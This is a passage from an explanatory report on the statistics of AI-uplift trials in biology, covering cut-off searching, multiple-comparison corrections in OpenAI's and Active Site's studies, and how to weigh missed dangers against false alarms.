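The tests overlap, since anyone who reaches 9 has also reached 8, so testing several thresholds inflates false alarms less than running the same number of unrelated tests would. Suppose that in a large study, 30 percent of people reach 7, 20 percent reach 8 and 10 percent reach 9, with or without AI access. A researcher who tests all three thresholds and reports only the strongest result would still raise the false alarm rate from 5 to about 10 percent.

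Medical researchers have often gone further, trying every possible cut-off and keeping the one with the smallest p-value, the practice Royston and colleagues warned about. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) called this the minimum P-value method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Altman (1998) complained in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* that cancer journals were still publishing such analyses.

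Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, show how searching for the best cut-off can mislead. They looked at the share of tumour cells copying their DNA in each of 109 breast cancer patients. The best cut-off was 10.7 percent. Patients above it had 2.4 times the rate of relapse, new cancer or death, with a p-value of 0.007. Correcting for the search raised the p-value to 0.123.

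They then shuffled the tumour measurements among the patients, so that any link with survival would be due to chance, and searched for the best cut-off again. In 100 repetitions, the search found a significant result 44 times. With the correction, it found 5, the number expected at a 5 percent significance level. The search also exaggerated the size of the effect, and none of the 100 uncorrected estimates was close to zero. In separate simulations with no real effect, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 60 percent of the time.

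A recent brain cancer study, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, deliberately repeated the exercise with the activity of one gene. In one set of patients, the best cut-off gave a p-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction. In another, correction raised the p-value from 0.03 to 0.50. In a third, the best cut-off gave the opposite result, with high activity appearing to protect patients.

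These researchers split a predictor, whereas uplift researchers split the outcome, but searching for the best split causes the same problem. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that researchers should never search for a split this way. The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold without looking at the results, as Altman (1991) recommended in *Categorising continuous variables*. Researchers who want to try several thresholds can correct for the search by shuffling. They find the largest difference in success rates across all the thresholds, randomly reassign people to arms thousands of times, and see how often the largest difference in the shuffled data is at least as big. This automatically accounts for the overlap between thresholds.

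OpenAI reported results at all four of its thresholds and found nothing significant at any of them, so testing several thresholds did not produce a false positive. A later study that reported only its most striking threshold would deserve much more suspicion.

### Active Site's choices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI's. Active Site registered one primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, and tested it at the full 5 percent level. It also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes. It did not correct these for multiple comparisons because it reasoned that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill, so a correction would be "overly conservative".

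That reasoning holds for someone asking about one particular skill, such as whether AI access helps with cell culture, because the number of other tasks in the trial is irrelevant. But someone who looks through all four results and concludes that AI access helps with something has to account for the number of tests, because four independent tests have up to a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Active Site's pooled model is an alternative to correction because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

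The number of comparisons to correct for made no difference in the main analysis, because none of the four results was significant even without a correction. It matters more in the analysis of people who attended nearly every session, where cell culture had a p-value of 0.025. Correcting for four tasks would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the result would no longer be significant.

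Whether a result is significant can depend on which tests are corrected together, as the speed results show. A one-sided test of how quickly people succeeded at cell culture gave a p-value of 0.012, which is significant after correcting for the four tasks. Adding time to complete the whole core sequence, which Active Site had specified as another exploratory outcome, lowers the threshold to 0.01, and the result is no longer significant. Researchers should choose the list of tests in advance, because no formula can determine which list is right.

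Active Site also changed parts of its plan. It replaced a large-sample test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded. The change also applied to cell culture, even though 95 people succeeded there and the original test would have worked well. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059 for that task, while the original test gives about 0.04, so the change removed a nominally significant result. This makes it hard to suspect the researchers of steering towards a positive finding. Neither p-value would be significant after a correction for four tasks.

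After the trial ended, Active Site lowered the standard for success in virus production fivefold. It explained that it had supplied too little material for participants to meet the original standard, and it set the new one to match what its own staff could achieve. The researchers made the change before they knew who was in which arm, which reduces the concern that they moved the threshold to get a better result.

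Choosing the threshold without knowing which arm each participant was in protects against the kind of false alarm that Holländer and colleagues found. If AI access makes no difference, such a threshold is as likely to favour one arm as the other, even if the researchers have seen everybody's scores. Lowering the threshold still changes what success means. Someone who produced a fifth of the original amount now counts as a success, but may be further from a real capability than the original standard implied.

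Kelly and colleagues advise researchers not to change their measures during a study and, if they have to change them, to report both the original and revised analyses. For virus production, that would mean giving the number of successes in each arm at both standards, so that readers could see whether the choice of standard affected the result.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

All these corrections reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing a real effect. OpenAI's correction therefore made a missed danger more likely, even though OpenAI believed that missing one could be much worse than a false alarm.

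A simple calculation shows how far the usual levels are from that priority. Suppose a model either raises scores by 0.70 standard deviations, which would be dangerous, or has no effect, and both are equally likely beforehand. A developer runs one test with 25 people per arm. The best significance level is the one that minimises the expected cost:

(chance of danger) × (chance of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + (chance of no danger) × (chance of a false alarm) × (cost of a false alarm)

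| Significance level | Chance of missing the danger | Relative costs that would make this level the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.5% | A miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm |
| 11% | 11% | The two cost the same |
| 5% | 20% | A false alarm costs 2.7 times as much as a miss |
| 0.5% | 54% | A false alarm costs 27 times as much |
| 0.1% | 73% | A false alarm costs 98 times as much |

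On these assumptions, correcting for 50 tests makes sense only for someone who would rather miss 97 dangerous models than raise one false alarm. If only one model in ten has the effect, the 5 percent level is best when a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. The 0.1 percent level would still make sense only if a false alarm were about 11 times as bad as a miss, whereas OpenAI believes a miss is worse.

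False alarms also do harm, because they can delay useful models or lead developers to block legitimate biologists from getting help. If a developer ran ten independent tests at the 38 percent level, it would get at least one false alarm more than 99 percent of the time, and people would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. The case for a lenient level is therefore much stronger for one primary outcome than for every test in a study.

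Kelly and colleagues are more worried about false alarms. They argue that early studies can set bad precedents in a new field where researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and they list uncorrected multiple comparisons among the threats to a trial's conclusions. They recommend a single primary outcome, or a combined score with weights that the researchers justify and register in advance. They also recommend planning the sample around a significance level of 0.5 percent or lower and an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. An 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect in a one-sided test requires roughly 150 to 260 people per arm. Their guidelines allow a less strict level for direct replications and very large registered studies.

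Kelly and colleagues wrote their guidelines for all trials of AI assistance, including those that test whether it helps programmers or doctors. A strict significance level makes a company less likely to claim wrongly that its product is useful, but it also makes researchers studying dangerous assistance more likely to miss a real effect that should serve as a warning.

A developer can get much of the protection against both false alarms and missed effects by testing in two stages. For example, it could first run a study with 25 people per arm at a 10 percent level, then follow up any positive result with a new study of 50 people per arm at 5 percent. A harmless model would test positive in both studies only 0.5 percent of the time, the level Kelly and colleagues recommend. The two studies together would detect an effect of 0.70 standard deviations about 86 percent of the time, compared with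 46 percent for the first study alone at the 0.5 percent level. This suits OpenAI's idea of a tripwire, because a false alarm in the first study would lead only to another study. The developer would need to be careful with the model during the second study.

When a developer uses the equivalence tests described earlier to try to show that a model is safe, a false positive means calling a dangerous model safe, so a strict significance level is the cautious choice. But the developer doesn't need to correct for five tests if it promises to call the model safe only when the model passes all five. A model that is dangerous on even one task has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that task's test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing all five. The developer does need a larger study, because a safe model has five chances to fail.
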